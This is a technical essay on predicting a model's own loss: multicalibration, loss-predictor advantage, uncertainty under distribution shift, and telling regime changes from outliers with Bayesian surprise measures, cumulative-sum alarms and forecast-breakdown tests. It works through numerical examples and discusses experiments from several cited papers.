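Most of the novelty scores for images apply fixed formulas to a network's features or outputs, whereas a loss predictor learns from a model's mistakes. To train one, researchers run the finished model on labelled examples held out from its training, record its loss on each, and fit a second model to predict that loss from the input. The loss predictor can then estimate the loss on a new input before anyone knows the outcome, but training it requires past outcomes.

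It also has to beat an estimate that costs nothing. A probabilistic forecast implies an expected loss of its own, which Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, use as the baseline. Let the outcome $y$ be 1 or 0, and let $p$ be the forecast probability of 1. If $\ell$ is the log loss, the baseline is the forecast's entropy $H(p)$. For squared loss it is $p(1-p)$. The advantage of a loss predictor $L$ is the amount by which it reduces the squared error in estimating the loss:

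$$\mathrm{adv}(L)=\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell-H(p))^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell-L)^2\big].$$

### Two groups with the same forecast

Suppose a model forecasts a probability of 0.8 for everyone in two equally large groups. The outcome is 1 for all of group A and 60% of group B, or 80% overall, so the model is calibrated. The entropy of its forecast is 0.500 nats in both groups, but its true average log loss is 0.223 nats in A and 0.778 nats in B.

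A loss predictor that can see which group a case belongs to will learn those two numbers. Its mean squared error is 0.2306, against 0.3075 for the entropy, an advantage of 0.0769. The predictor also helps to find wrong answers. If a user reads every forecast of 0.8 as "yes", the answer is never wrong in group A and is wrong 40% of the time in group B. The predicted loss therefore adds 0.164 nats of information per prediction about whether the answer is wrong. The entropy adds none, because it is the same for every case.

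Recalibrating the forecast would not help, because a correction that depends only on the forecast treats the two groups alike. The model needs to be right within each group, which ordinary calibration does not require. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes a medical predictor that is calibrated over all patients but not for those with a certain medical history, who are too few to affect the overall calibration error much.

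### The theorem

Multicalibration closes this loophole by requiring calibration within every subgroup that a given class of functions can pick out. Let each function $c$ in a class $\mathcal{C}$ assign every case a weight between −1 and 1, using the forecast and whatever else is known about the case. The multicalibration error is

$$\mathrm{MCE}(\mathcal{C},p)=\max_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\Big|\mathbb{E}\big[(y-p)\,c\big]\Big|.$$

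If $c$ is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, the expectation is the group's average forecast error multiplied by its share of the cases. A richer class can pick out more groups, which makes the requirement stricter.

Gollakota and colleagues prove that a loss predictor can beat the model's own estimate if and only if the model violates multicalibration. The proof starts from the fact that $y$ takes only two values, which makes the loss a straight line in $y$:

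$$\ell-H(p)=(y-p)\,H'(p).$$

For log loss, the left side is the excess surprise, and the slope $H'(p)$ is $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$. Predicting the loss better than the entropy does therefore means predicting the excess surprise from information known in advance.

Now take a class $\mathcal{F}$ of loss predictors, and let $\mathcal{C}$ contain the function $(f-H(p))\,H'(p)$ for each $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$. Then

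$$\tfrac12\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\mathrm{adv}(f)\;\le\;\mathrm{MCE}(\mathcal{C},p)\;\le\;\sqrt{\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}'}\mathrm{adv}(f)}.$$

The larger class $\mathcal{F}'$ also contains mixtures of each $f$ with the model's own estimate. The theorem assumes losses between 0 and 1, so it applies to log loss only if the forecasts are kept away from 0 and 1.

For the left inequality, let $d=L-H(p)$ be the difference between the two estimates of the loss. Expanding the squares gives

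$$\mathrm{adv}(L)=2\,\mathbb{E}\big[d\,(\ell-H(p))\big]-\mathbb{E}[d^2]\;\le\;2\,\mathbb{E}\big[d\,H'(p)\,(y-p)\big].$$

The last expectation is a calibration error weighted by $d\,H'(p)$, so an advantage of $\alpha$ means this error is at least $\alpha/2$. In the two-group example, $d$ is −0.277 in A and 0.277 in B, and the weighted error is 0.0769, twice the guaranteed minimum.

The proof of the right inequality builds a loss predictor from a violation. Suppose some $d$ between −1 and 1 has $\mathbb{E}[d\,H'(p)(y-p)]=\beta>0$. Adding $\beta d$ to the model's own estimate gives an advantage of $2\beta^2-\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[d^2]$, which is at least $\beta^2$. Clipping the prediction to the range of possible losses never reduces this advantage. If the expectation is negative, reversing the sign of $d$ gives the same result. The guarantee is weak for small violations because it is quadratic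 in $\beta$. For example, a violation of 0.1 guarantees an advantage of only 0.01, which could easily be missed with a small test set.

### What an advantage reveals

The theorem limits what a loss predictor can contribute, because anyone who finds a multicalibration violation can use it to improve the model. In the example, the repaired model would forecast 1.0 for A and 0.6 for B. Its entropies, 0 and 0.673 nats, would equal its true losses, so the loss predictor would have no advantage. On data from a single distribution, a loss predictor that uses the same inputs as the model therefore adds information only while the model has a fixable fault.

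This matters less when the user can't retrain the model, or has information that its developers lacked. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that buys an X-ray classifier but also has doctors' observations and patients' histories. A loss predictor that uses this extra information can predict the classifier's loss better than the classifier does, even if the classifier is multicalibrated for every function of the X-ray. It also matters less when a model's output provides no estimate of its loss. The image-outlining system Segment Anything includes a module that predicts how well each outline will overlap the correct one, and its outlines do not necessarily come with an entropy that could be used instead.

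The exception is a forecast of 0.5, which has a log loss of 0.693 whatever happens, because the slope $H'(0.5)$ is zero. A model could forecast 0.5 both for a group in which the outcome is always 1 and for a group in which it is always 0. It would be severely miscalibrated, but a loss predictor would gain nothing from this because the entropy already gives the correct loss. Close to 0.5, the effect is weak. The same calibration error changes the expected loss about seven times as much at a forecast of 0.8 as at 0.55. Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several losses that are insensitive to miscalibration at different forecasts when checking a model for multicalibration through loss prediction.

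Their experiments used two public datasets, one on credit-card defaults and one on a bank's marketing. They trained six kinds of model (naive Bayes, support vector machines, decision trees, random forests, logistic regression and neural networks) and four kinds of loss predictor, which predicted squared loss. They measured calibration error within 13 subgroups in the credit data and 15 in the bank data, defined by features such as occupation, education and gender, and took the worst subgroup's error as the multicalibration error.

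Loss predictors of every kind had a larger advantage over models with larger errors. For the poorly calibrated models (decision trees, support vector machines and naive Bayes), the advantage was also larger in subgroups with worse calibration. For logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, it was negligible in every subgroup. A loss predictor trained on the same columns of data is therefore unlikely to add much to one of these better-calibrated models.

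### Separating ignorance from noise

A high predicted loss may mean that the model is poor or that the outcome is largely random. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, whose title stands for direct epistemic uncertainty prediction, try to isolate the part that a better model could remove. They train an error predictor $e(x)$ on held-out losses, then subtract an estimate $a(x)$ of the loss that even the best possible forecast would incur:

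$$u(x)=e(x)-a(x).$$

The target, called the excess risk, differs from mean excess surprise, which subtracts the entropy of the model's own forecast instead of the true noise. The two-group example shows how much this difference can matter (all figures in nats).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True mean log loss | 0.223 | 0.778 |
| Entropy of the forecast | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Mean excess surprise | −0.277 | 0.277 |
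| Loss of the best possible forecast | 0 | 0.673 |
| Excess risk | 0.223 | 0.105 |

B is the bigger concern for someone deciding whether to act on a forecast, because its loss is higher, but someone deciding where to improve the model would gain more from A, because all of its loss is avoidable. Lahlou and colleagues were mainly interested in the second use, to help learning systems choose which data to collect next.

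Lahlou and colleagues argue that an error predictor trained on real errors can detect an error that all members of an ensemble share, while disagreement between the members cannot. The noise estimate $a(x)$ is harder to obtain. It can be computed from repeated measurements on the same input, such as biologists' replicate assays, but most datasets have only one outcome per input. When there is only one, Lahlou and colleagues set $a(x)$ to zero, which leaves an ordinary loss predictor. They did this in their image experiments, so those experiments do not test the effect of subtracting $a(x)$.

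In the main image test, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 and measured how well each uncertainty score ranked the network's losses on photographs of house numbers. To give the error predictor foreign examples to learn from, they trained copies of the network on eight of the ten classes, treated the other two as foreign, and trained the error predictor on the copies' losses. Its inputs were the log-density of the image (a measure of input surprise), a variance from DUE (another uncertainty method), and a marker for whether the image was in the training set. The table gives each score's rank correlation with the loss on house numbers, where 1 would be a perfect ordering.

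| Score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Dropout sampling | 0.287 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.381 |
| Density, used directly | 0.305 |
| Variance, used directly | 0.378 |
| Error predictor: variance and marker | 0.401 |
| Error predictor: density and marker | 0.403 |
| Error predictor: density, variance and marker | 0.426 |
| Error predictor: image only | 0.352 |

Adding density to variance raised the correlation from 0.401 to 0.426. The gain is small, but it is unusually direct evidence that input surprise improves on uncertainty alone when the weights are learned from data. The error predictor that received only the image did worse than the ensemble, so most of the benefit came from giving it good summaries. The full error predictor and the ensemble had the same AUROC, 0.933, at telling house numbers from familiar images.

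House numbers belong to none of the ten classes in this test, so Lahlou and colleagues set the correct answer to zero for every class. The loss then depends only on the network's outputs and grows with any confidence it places in a class. Anyone who knew that an image was a house number could compute the loss exactly, without a second network. A more ordinary test used distorted CIFAR-10 images, which keep their correct labels. For every type of distortion, the error predictor's scores followed the network's errors more closely than the baselines did. The baselines did not include plain softmax confidence, which Jaeger and colleagues found hard to beat.

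### Deciding which predictions to withhold

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare a loss predictor with softmax confidence. A selective classifier withholds its least confident predictions. If it is right on 80% of all cases and is more confident in every correct prediction than in any wrong one, it can answer 80% of cases without a mistake. Its ranking error is the accuracy it loses, at a given coverage (the share of cases it answers), by choosing the wrong cases to answer.

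Rabanser and Papernot use the theorem to argue that the ranking error is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{adv}}$, where adv is the largest advantage that any loss predictor in the class can achieve. The bound is wrong as stated, because the proof drops a division by the coverage. Suppose a classifier has about 90% confidence in every answer, but slightly more in the tenth of its answers that are wrong. If it answers only the most confident tenth (a coverage of 0.1), its accuracy is 0 when it could have been 1, so its ranking error is 1. No loss predictor can have an advantage above about 0.09, which gives a bound of 0.42. Restoring the division raises the bound to 4.2, which is true but useless because the ranking error can't exceed 1. A small advantage is therefore little reassurance to someone who plans to accept only the few most confident predictions.

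Their experiments are more useful than the bound. They trained image classifiers on 80% of the training data and used the rest to fit a loss predictor, a small network that predicted errors from the classifier's internal features. The baseline was one minus the largest softmax probability. On CIFAR-10 the loss predictor's advantage over the baseline changed little after the first round of training. On CIFAR-100 it grew considerably for softmax confidence, with or without temperature scaling, but hardly grew for an ensemble of five networks or for self-adaptive training, which teaches a single network when to withhold an answer. On StanfordCars, a dataset of 196 car models, the advantage was small only for the ensemble.

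These figures are changes since the first round, so a value near zero does not rule out an advantage. They still suggest that an ensemble already provides much of what a loss predictor adds to a single network's confidence.

### When the distribution shifts

The theorem takes all its expectations over one distribution, but a warning signal matters most when the distribution changes. In the two-group example, suppose B grows from half of all cases to 90%. Then suppose its true rate also falls from 0.6 to 0.3, which raises B's loss from 0.778 to 1.194. The table gives averages over both groups, in nats.

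| Situation | True loss | Entropy | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| B is 90% of cases | 0.722 | 0.500 | 0.722 |
| B is 90%, with a true rate of 0.3 | 1.097 | 0.500 | 0.722 |

The loss predictor detects the change in the mix, which the entropy misses completely. Neither detects the fall in B's rate before outcomes arrive.

The change in the mix is a covariate shift, and the mathematics of reweighting explains why the loss predictor copes with it. Let $w(x)$ be the density ratio, which is how common an input is in the new data divided by how common it was in the old. Then

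$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\big[(y-p)\,c\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[w(x)\,(y-p)\,c\big].$$

A model that is multicalibrated on the old data for every function $w\,c$ is therefore multicalibrated on the new data for every $c$. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) shows that, if the class is also rich enough to improve on any poor forecast, the model's squared error on the new data is close to the lowest possible. Matching the density ratio exactly is hard, and *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) treats transfer when the class can only approximate it.

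In the example, $w$ is 0.2 for A and 1.8 for B, so it depends only on the group, which is an input to the loss predictor. Weighting by $w$ would fail if the shift depended on something missing from those inputs. Suppose B consists of two equal subgroups with true rates of 0.9 and 0.3, and later only the second remains. The relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed within either subgroup, but a loss predictor that records only "B" cannot distinguish this shift from the fall in B's rate to 0.3, and its estimate stays at 0.778. A group that was absent from the old data is an even harder case, because no finite weight can represent it. Holding out whole classes, as Lahlou and colleagues did, trains the error predictor on unfamiliar inputs, but the next unfamiliar class may not resemble the held-out ones.

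Concept drift is harder to handle. Wu and colleagues extend multicalibration to functions of both the input and the outcome, so that the density ratio can describe a change in the relation between them. If the class of functions contains the ratio for every distribution the model might be used on, no rescaling of a multicalibrated forecast can improve it much on any of them. But such a forecast may not exist. If B's rate falls from 0.6 to 0.3, a separate forecast for B cannot be right both before and after the change. A single forecast for everyone fails too, because with groups of equal size the overall rate falls from 0.8 to 0.65. The developers would also have to know in advance which drifts to prepare for.

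Drift can make a loss predictor worse than the entropy. If the groups stay equal in size and B's true rate rises to 1.0, the predictor's advantage falls from 0.077 to −0.077, because it still predicts a high loss for B, where the model now does well. Without new outcomes, it will keep estimating 0.778 for B, whether the true average loss is 0.223 or 1.194. The same limit applies to robot collision predictors that learn from past outcomes, and to monitoring systems that rely on an error estimator.

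## Telling a lasting change from a single odd observation

Outcome surprise can respond to concept drift as soon as the first new outcome arrives, unlike a model's entropy or a fixed loss predictor. But a single very improbable outcome is ambiguous. It may mean that a new regime has begun and the old data are now misleading. It may also be a one-off, in which case the old data are still the best guide and retraining on that outcome would make the model worse.

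### The cannon experiment

In *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning*, Nassar, Bruckner and Frank (2019) asked 39 people to play a video game based on this ambiguity. An invisible cannon at the centre of a circle fired one ball per turn, and before each shot the player placed a shield where they expected the ball to land. The balls scattered around the cannon's aim, so players had to work out the aim from earlier shots.

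In the changepoint condition, the cannon's aim stayed fixed until it jumped to a random angle, which happened with a probability of 0.14 on each turn. In the oddball condition, the aim drifted slowly, and 14% of the balls landed at random places regardless of the aim. A ball far from the shield was surprising in both conditions, but it indicated where the next balls would land only in the changepoint condition. Players completed 240 turns of each condition. They knew which condition applied, because the team had explained both and let them practise with the cannon in view.

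The measure of learning was how far a player moved the shield as a fraction of the error. If the ball lands 40 degrees from the shield and the player moves it 10 degrees that way, the learning rate is 0.25. The best learning rate depends on two quantities. Let $\tau$ be the share of the uncertainty about the next ball that comes from not knowing the aim, and let $\Omega$ be the probability that the latest ball came from a rare event (a jump or an oddball). Then, to a good approximation,

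$$\alpha_{\text{changepoint}}=\tau+\Omega(1-\tau),\qquad \alpha_{\text{oddball}}=\tau(1-\Omega).$$

With $\tau=0.2$, a ball that is certainly ordinary gets a learning rate of 0.2 in both conditions. If $\Omega$ is 0.9, the rate rises to 0.92 in the changepoint condition and drops to 0.02 in the oddball condition.

The players behaved roughly like this. In a regression predicting their shield movements, surprise had no consistent effect across the two conditions (coefficient 0.03, p = 0.43) but a large effect whose direction depended on the condition (0.71, t = 9.9). The regression also included uncertainty about the aim, so surprise explained part of the learning that uncertainty did not.

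Nassar and colleagues also recorded the players' brain activity with scalp electrodes (EEG), focusing on the P300, a positive voltage that appears about 300 milliseconds after an unexpected event. The P300 grew after both jumps and oddballs, but a larger one predicted more learning in the changepoint condition and less in the oddball condition. This conflicts with an influential theory that the P300 reflects the updating of working memory, in which case a larger P300 should go with more learning in both conditions. The P300 therefore tracked surprise, and some later process presumably determined how that surprise affected learning.

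The team found no EEG signal that distinguished jumps from oddballs after correcting for multiple comparisons. The brain may still have such a signal, since scalp electrodes miss much of its activity. The task's design makes the P300 result more convincing. The shield's size varied at random and stayed hidden until later in the turn, so a player who saw the ball land didn't yet know whether the shield had blocked it. The response to the landing is therefore unlikely to be a response to success or failure.

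The experiment shows that the same surprise can justify opposite reactions. The players knew the condition in advance, so the experiment can't show how anyone would infer it from the data.

### Hazard rate and Bayes-factor surprise

Inferring a change from data requires some assumption about how often changes happen. The simplest is that a change has the same probability $h$, called the hazard rate, at every step. O'Reilly (2013), in *Making predictions in a changing world*, points out that someone who expects a change every 10,000 observations should demand more evidence than someone who expects one every ten.

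Suppose the current regime produces observations from $N(0,1)$. When the regime changes, the mean jumps to a value from $N(0,100)$ while the noise keeps its variance of 1, so the first observation after a change comes from $N(0,101)$. Let the hazard rate be 0.01 and the next observation be 4. Its density is 0.000134 under the current regime and 0.0367 under a new one, and Bayes' rule gives the probability of a change:

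$$\frac{0.01\times 0.0367}{0.01\times 0.0367+0.99\times 0.000134}\approx 0.73.$$

With a hazard rate of one in ten, the probability of a change would be 0.97, and with one in 10,000 it would be 0.03. The observation and the forecast are the same in all three cases.

Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise*, turned this calculation into a definition of surprise. Their measure is the ratio of the two densities,

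$$B=\frac{p_0(y)}{p_t(y)},$$

where $p_t$ is the current forecast and $p_0$ is the forecast of someone who has only the prior and no data from the current regime. Here $B$ is 274. They prove that exact Bayesian inference mixes two beliefs, one that adds the new observation to the old data and one that throws the old data away and starts again from the new observation. The weight on starting again is

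$$\gamma=\frac{mB}{1+mB},\qquad m=\frac{h}{1-h},$$

which is also the probability of a change, 0.73. In the example, starting again gives an estimated mean of 3.96 and keeping the old regime gives 0, so the combined estimate is 2.91.

The logarithm of $B$ is the outcome surprise under the current regime, 8.92 nats, minus the outcome surprise under a new one, 3.31 nats. Surprise is therefore evidence of a change only to the extent that a new regime would have made the observation less surprising. An observer who has just started still uses the prior, $N(0,101)$, as the forecast, and a new regime would give the same forecast. An observation of 30 then has an excess surprise of 4 nats, but $B$ is exactly 1 and the probability of a change stays at 0.01.

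The example also assumes that we know the current regime exactly. Usually its parameters are uncertain, and the best estimate of them depends on when the regime began. Bayesian changepoint methods handle this with the run length $r$, the number of observations since the regime began, counting the latest. They keep a weight $w(r)$ for every possible run length, each with its own forecast $p(y\mid r)$ based only on the data since that start. After a new observation,

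$$w_{\text{new}}(r+1)\propto(1-h)\,p(y\mid r)\,w(r),\qquad w_{\text{new}}(1)\propto h\,p_0(y).$$

With each observation, every old run either continues or gives way to a new run of length 1. A run that continues gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted the observation. After 1,000 observations there are 1,000 possible run lengths to track, so the amount of computation grows with time. Much of the work in this field consists of approximations that need less computation, including three algorithms that Liakoni and colleagues propose.

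### What a second observation adds

Suppose the model also allows outliers, which occur with a probability of 0.05 per observation and come from the same wide distribution, $N(0,101)$. A value of 4 is equally likely under an outlier and a change, so the odds stay at their prior value of five to one in favor of an outlier. The probability of a change is now 0.16, down from 0.73 without outliers. The probability of an outlier is 0.79, and the remaining 0.05 is the probability of an extreme but ordinary draw. The estimated mean moves to 0.62 instead of 2.91. Yet the excess surprise, measured against the forecast $N(0,1)$, is 7.5 nats with or without outliers.

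The next observation does much more to settle the matter, because a new regime persists and an outlier does not.

| Second observation | Total excess surprise of both (nats) | Probability that the regime changed at the first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 7 | 0.004 |
| −4 | 15 | 0.15 |

A second 4 makes a change almost certain, and a return to 0 makes one very unlikely. An observation of −4, in the last row, is exactly as surprising as one of 4 under the old forecast, but it does not fit a new regime centred near 4. Two outliers therefore become the most likely explanation, and the probability of a change at either step is 0.28. Adding up the surprises under the old forecast gives the same total for the first and last rows, because the sum ignores whether the two observations agree with each other.

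If the model allows for changes, the first surprise also affects its later uncertainty. O'Reilly notes that uncertainty about the state of the environment generally rises when a change seems to have occurred, because there are few observations of the new state. In the example, the variance of the next ordinary observation rises from 1 to 3.2 after the first 4, so the uncertainty of the next prediction already includes much of what the surprise revealed. A model with fixed parameters still forecasts $N(0,1)$. We should therefore expect past surprise to add more information beyond the model's own uncertainty when the model is fixed than when it infers changes as it goes.

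### Adding surprise up into an alarm

Someone who monitors a fixed model often has no credible hazard rate and no distribution for the next regime. The cumulative-sum test needs neither. It adds up excess surprise $e_t$, subtracts a small allowance $k$ at each step, and never lets the total fall below zero:

$$G_t=\max(0,\;G_{t-1}+e_t-k).$$

While the forecast is right, the allowance $k$ pulls the total $G$ back towards zero. If a change raises the average excess surprise above $k$, $G$ climbs, and the alarm sounds when it exceeds a threshold $b$. Detecting a forecast that has become too wide requires a second sum in the opposite direction.

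Let $k=1$ and $b=8$. A single observation of 4 raises the total to 6.5. If the next observations are near 0, each lowers the total by about 1.5, so it returns to zero after five. If the next observation is another 4 instead, the total rises to 13 and triggers the alarm. A −4 at that point has the same effect, for the reason just given.

A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays detection. If the true mean moves to 2, excess surprise averages 2 nats and the total climbs by about 1 per observation, so raising the threshold from 8 to 13 delays the alarm by about five observations. It also makes false alarms roughly 110 times rarer, because their frequency falls exponentially as the threshold rises. This is a very good tradeoff if the observations really are normal.

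At a threshold of 8, 66% of outliers drawn from $N(0,101)$ would set off a false alarm by themselves, and raising the threshold to 13 only lowers this to 59%. It is more effective to cap what any one observation can contribute. With a cap of 5 and a threshold of 8, the alarm requires at least two surprising observations close together. The drawback is that even an enormous change takes two observations to detect.

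When the likely failure is a shift in the mean, summing errors works better than summing surprise, because errors keep their sign. The table below compares a rule that reacts to single large errors with a test that keeps a sum for each direction, using an allowance of half a standard deviation. Waiting times are average numbers of observations, assuming normal errors with a standard deviation of 1.

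| Rule | Wait until a false alarm | Delay after the mean shifts by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any single error beyond 3 | 370 | 44 |
| Cumulative sum, threshold 4 | 168 | 8.4 |
| Cumulative sum, threshold 5 | 465 | 10.4 |

With a threshold of 5, the cumulative sum is better than the single-error rule on both counts because it adds up many small errors that the other rule ignores. A shift of this size raises excess surprise by only half a nat on average, which is easy to miss in any one observation.

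### Four families of surprise

The calculations so far have used outcome surprise and the probability of a change. Modirshanechi and colleagues put these in different families in their taxonomy. In their example, someone expects sunshine, opens the curtains and sees snow. That person may feel surprised because the expectation was wrong, or because the weather forecast now deserves less trust.

Their four families are prediction surprise, change-point detection surprise, confidence-corrected surprise and information gain surprise, and they can rank the same events differently. Suppose two observers both expect a mean of 0, with noise of variance 1. The confident observer's belief about the mean has a variance of 0.01, as after about 100 observations, while the tentative observer's has a variance of 1, as after a single observation. Both then observe a value of 4. The table gives one measure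 from each family, assuming a hazard rate of 0.01, the same wide distribution for new regimes, and no outliers.

| Family | Measure | Confident observer | Tentative observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Outcome surprise, in nats | 8.8 | 5.3 |
| Change-point detection | Probability of a change | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| Confidence-corrected | Divergence of the current belief from that of a newcomer who has seen only the 4 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
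| Information gain | Divergence of the updated belief from the old one, assuming no change | 0.08 | 2.1 |

Information gain reverses the order. The confident observer has the best reason to suspect a new regime but barely changes their belief, because 100 earlier observations outweigh one. *Mutual Information Surprise* describes this as stubbornness that grows with the amount of data. The longer the old regime had lasted, the less sensitive a monitor based on information gain would be to a change.

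Change-point detection surprise is the only family of surprise measures that directly addresses whether the regime has changed. Its reliability still depends on the assumed hazard rate and the assumed alternatives. Adding outliers to the alternatives cut the probability of a regime change from 0.73 to 0.16 on the same data.

### Mutual information surprise

*Mutual Information Surprise* argues that a single observation is the wrong unit, and that a system should ask whether a batch of new data has changed how well its inputs predict its outputs. Mutual information measures this as the reduction in the entropy of the output from knowing the input. The signal is the change in its estimate, $\hat I$, after $m$ new observations join $n$ old ones:

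$$\mathrm{MIS}=\hat I_{n+m}-\hat I_n.$$

Estimates of mutual information move even when nothing has changed, so the paper derives limits for the normal movement. If the true mutual information is constant, then under some assumptions about the data the signal stays, with probability at least $1-\rho$, within

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{MIS}]\pm\frac{\sqrt{2m\log(2/\rho)}\,\log(m+n)}{m+n}.$$

With 100 old observations, 20 new ones, ten possible outputs and $\rho=0.1$, the limits are −0.42 and 0.45 nats. A value outside this range counts as a surprise. The method never reacts to a single observation, because you can't tell from one observation whether it is informative or simply wrong.

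The paper tests the signal on a toy system whose output is the last digit of a whole-number input. Each test starts with 100 observations and then adds new data of a different kind.

| New data | Did the process change? | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs, same rule | No | Within limits |
| The same input 100 times | No | Below |
| New inputs, random outputs | Yes | Below |
| Only inputs far from all earlier ones | No | Above |
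| Rule replaces random outputs | Yes | Above |
| New inputs with new output values | Yes, for the new inputs | Above |

The signal behaved as the paper predicted in all six cases. But in two of the five breaches, only the choice of inputs had changed, not the process. Those two breaches serve the paper's purpose, which is to tell an autonomous system when its learning has stalled or its exploration has become reckless, but they would be false alarms if taken as evidence of regime change. The paper proposes checking whether the entropy of the inputs or the entropy of the outputs given the inputs moved more, and suspecting the process only if the entropy of the outputs given the inputs did.

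The signal can also be slow. Suppose the rule changes so that every digit $d$ becomes $9-d$. Every prediction from the old rule is now wrong, and the first outcome would extremely surprise a confident forecaster. But inputs predict outputs as well under the new rule as under the old one, so mutual information within each regime is the same. The pooled estimate falls because the same input has now been paired with two different outputs. With 100 old observations, even under favourable assumptions, the estimate would cross the lower limit only after about 14 new ones.

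A more practical test used a simulated pollution map on which a new source appeared every 50 time steps. Ten sensors moved according to one of four sampling strategies, and a policy based on mutual information surprise adjusted the strategy and decided which old data to discard. The policy reduced the map's mean squared error by 69% and 76% for the two strategies that react to ordinary surprise. The reductions were 24% and 28% for the other two, which choose locations by predictive entropy and by disagreement within a small ensemble, so the policy helped even where uncertainty already guided the sampling. The reported results don't show how quickly or reliably the signal detected each new source, and some of the benefit may come from discarding old data sensibly.

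In the same test, the paper's cumulative-surprise alarm discarded all earlier data whenever the sum exceeded 2.3 nats. It went off constantly, and errors rose to between 3 and 37 times those of the unassisted strategies. The alarm summed raw surprise without subtracting the entropy, which is the surprise expected under the forecast. Even when a $N(0,1)$ forecast is perfectly correct, raw surprise averages 1.42 nats per observation, so the sum would typically pass 2.3 within about two observations. The result is a good argument for subtracting the expected surprise, but it is weak evidence about a cumulative-sum test that does so.

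### Waiting before deciding

*Surprise Reduction and Nullification in Bayesian and Inverse Bayesian Inference* (Shinohara, Morita and colleagues, 2026) addresses the confusion between changes and outliers. In its simulations, a hidden mean between 0 and 100 occasionally jumps, and outliers occur as often as jumps. Both events produce an observation from the same uniform distribution, so the first observation alone can't show which one occurred.

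The surprise nullification method waits one step before classifying a large error as a lasting change or an outlier. Meanwhile, it increases the variance of the current belief about the mean and the variance of the observation noise by the same factor. This favours neither explanation, whereas increasing only the first variance would favour a change and increasing only the second would favour an outlier. The method increases the variances only if the squared error exceeds the forecast variance, which for a normal forecast is exactly when excess surprise is positive.

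When the next observation arrives, the method compares the loosened update with a standard one and keeps whichever makes that observation less surprising. When jumps and outliers each made up 1% of observations, it kept the loosened update after 66% of jumps and 12% of outliers. This difference appeared as soon as the next observation arrived, whereas an adaptive Kalman filter, which tracks a moving quantity and assumes faster movement after large errors, took at least four steps to separate jumps from outliers most clearly.

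No single setting of that filter had lower total error than nullification both after jumps and after outliers. A Bayesian model that knew the true event rates did better than nullification after jumps and had lower overall error at every rate tested, but it recovered less well from outliers. When jumps and outliers each made up 5% of observations, some settings of the simpler methods also had lower overall error than nullification, because waiting adds error with every event.

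The simulations compared nullification with a simplified Bayesian method. After each observation, this method merges the possible explanations into a single normal belief, which discards a distinction that the next observation could resolve. In the earlier example, after a first observation of 4, the merged belief gives the second observation a learning rate of 0.66 if it is another 4 and 0.68 if it is 0. The estimated mean ends up at 2.9 after another 4 and at 0.2 after a 0, whereas keeping the explanations separate gives 3.8 and 0.01. The simulations therefore show that nullification recovers from outliers better than the simplified method, but they do not compare it with full Bayesian inference.

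It is attractive in practice because it needs neither a hazard rate nor an outlier rate, which users rarely know. It does need the normal noise variance, and the simulations used the true value. If a user set that variance too low, ordinary observations would trigger the loosening far more often.

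## Inflation forecasts: predicting when a model will break down

Most methods for telling a lasting change from an outlier work only after a surprising outcome has arrived. Economists have also tried to predict when a forecasting model will start to do badly. Giacomini and Rossi (2009), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, first test whether a model's forecasts have been worse than its earlier fit led users to expect. They then look for variables, known when a forecast is made, that predict how much worse than expected the next forecasts will be. The formulas and figures below come from the working-paper version, Giacomini and Rossi (2005).

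### Surprise losses

Let $L_{t+\tau}$ be the loss, usually the squared error, on a forecast made at time $t$ for $\tau$ periods ahead. Let $\bar L_t$ be the same model's average loss on the data used to fit it. The surprise loss is the difference:

$$SL_{t+\tau}=L_{t+\tau}-\bar L_t.$$

This is closely related to excess surprise. A least-squares model with constant noise has a predictive variance of about $\bar L_t$. If its forecast is a normal distribution with variance exactly $\bar L_t$, the excess surprise equals $SL_{t+\tau}/(2\bar L_t)$. The definition therefore already subtracts an uncertainty baseline, but the baseline is crude because it is the same for every forecast from a given fit.

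If the model is reliable, surprise losses should average zero. With $n$ forecasts, the test statistic is

$$t=\frac{\sqrt n\;\overline{SL}}{\hat\sigma},$$

where $\hat\sigma$ allows for losses that are correlated over time. A value above 1.645 indicates a breakdown at the 5% level. The test is one-sided, so it ignores unexpectedly small errors, but users who lose by overestimating risk, such as investors, can use a two-sided version.

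In an invented example, a model with one coefficient has an average squared error of 1.0 on the eight quarters used to fit it. It then forecasts the next eight quarters without being refitted.

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Surprise loss | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

The mean surprise loss is 1.0. The eight losses have a variance of 1.125 around their mean. We double this variance because the benchmark of 1.0 is itself an estimate from only eight quarters. If the losses are uncorrelated, $\hat\sigma$ is 1.5 and $t$ is 1.89, which counts as a breakdown under the test.

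The result is no longer statistically significant after a correction for overfitting. Even when nothing changes, a model fits the data it was estimated on better than it predicts new data. With $k$ coefficients, $m$ observations and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the gap averages about $2k\sigma^2/m$, which is 0.25 here if $\sigma^2 = 1$. Subtracting it leaves a mean of 0.75 and a $t$ of 1.41. Eight quarters are too few to trust either result. The correction also matters in larger samples. Giacomini and Rossi simulated a stable process and refitted the model to the latest 50 observations before each of 150 forecasts. The uncorrected test raised a false alarm in 49% of simulations, and the corrected one in 7%.

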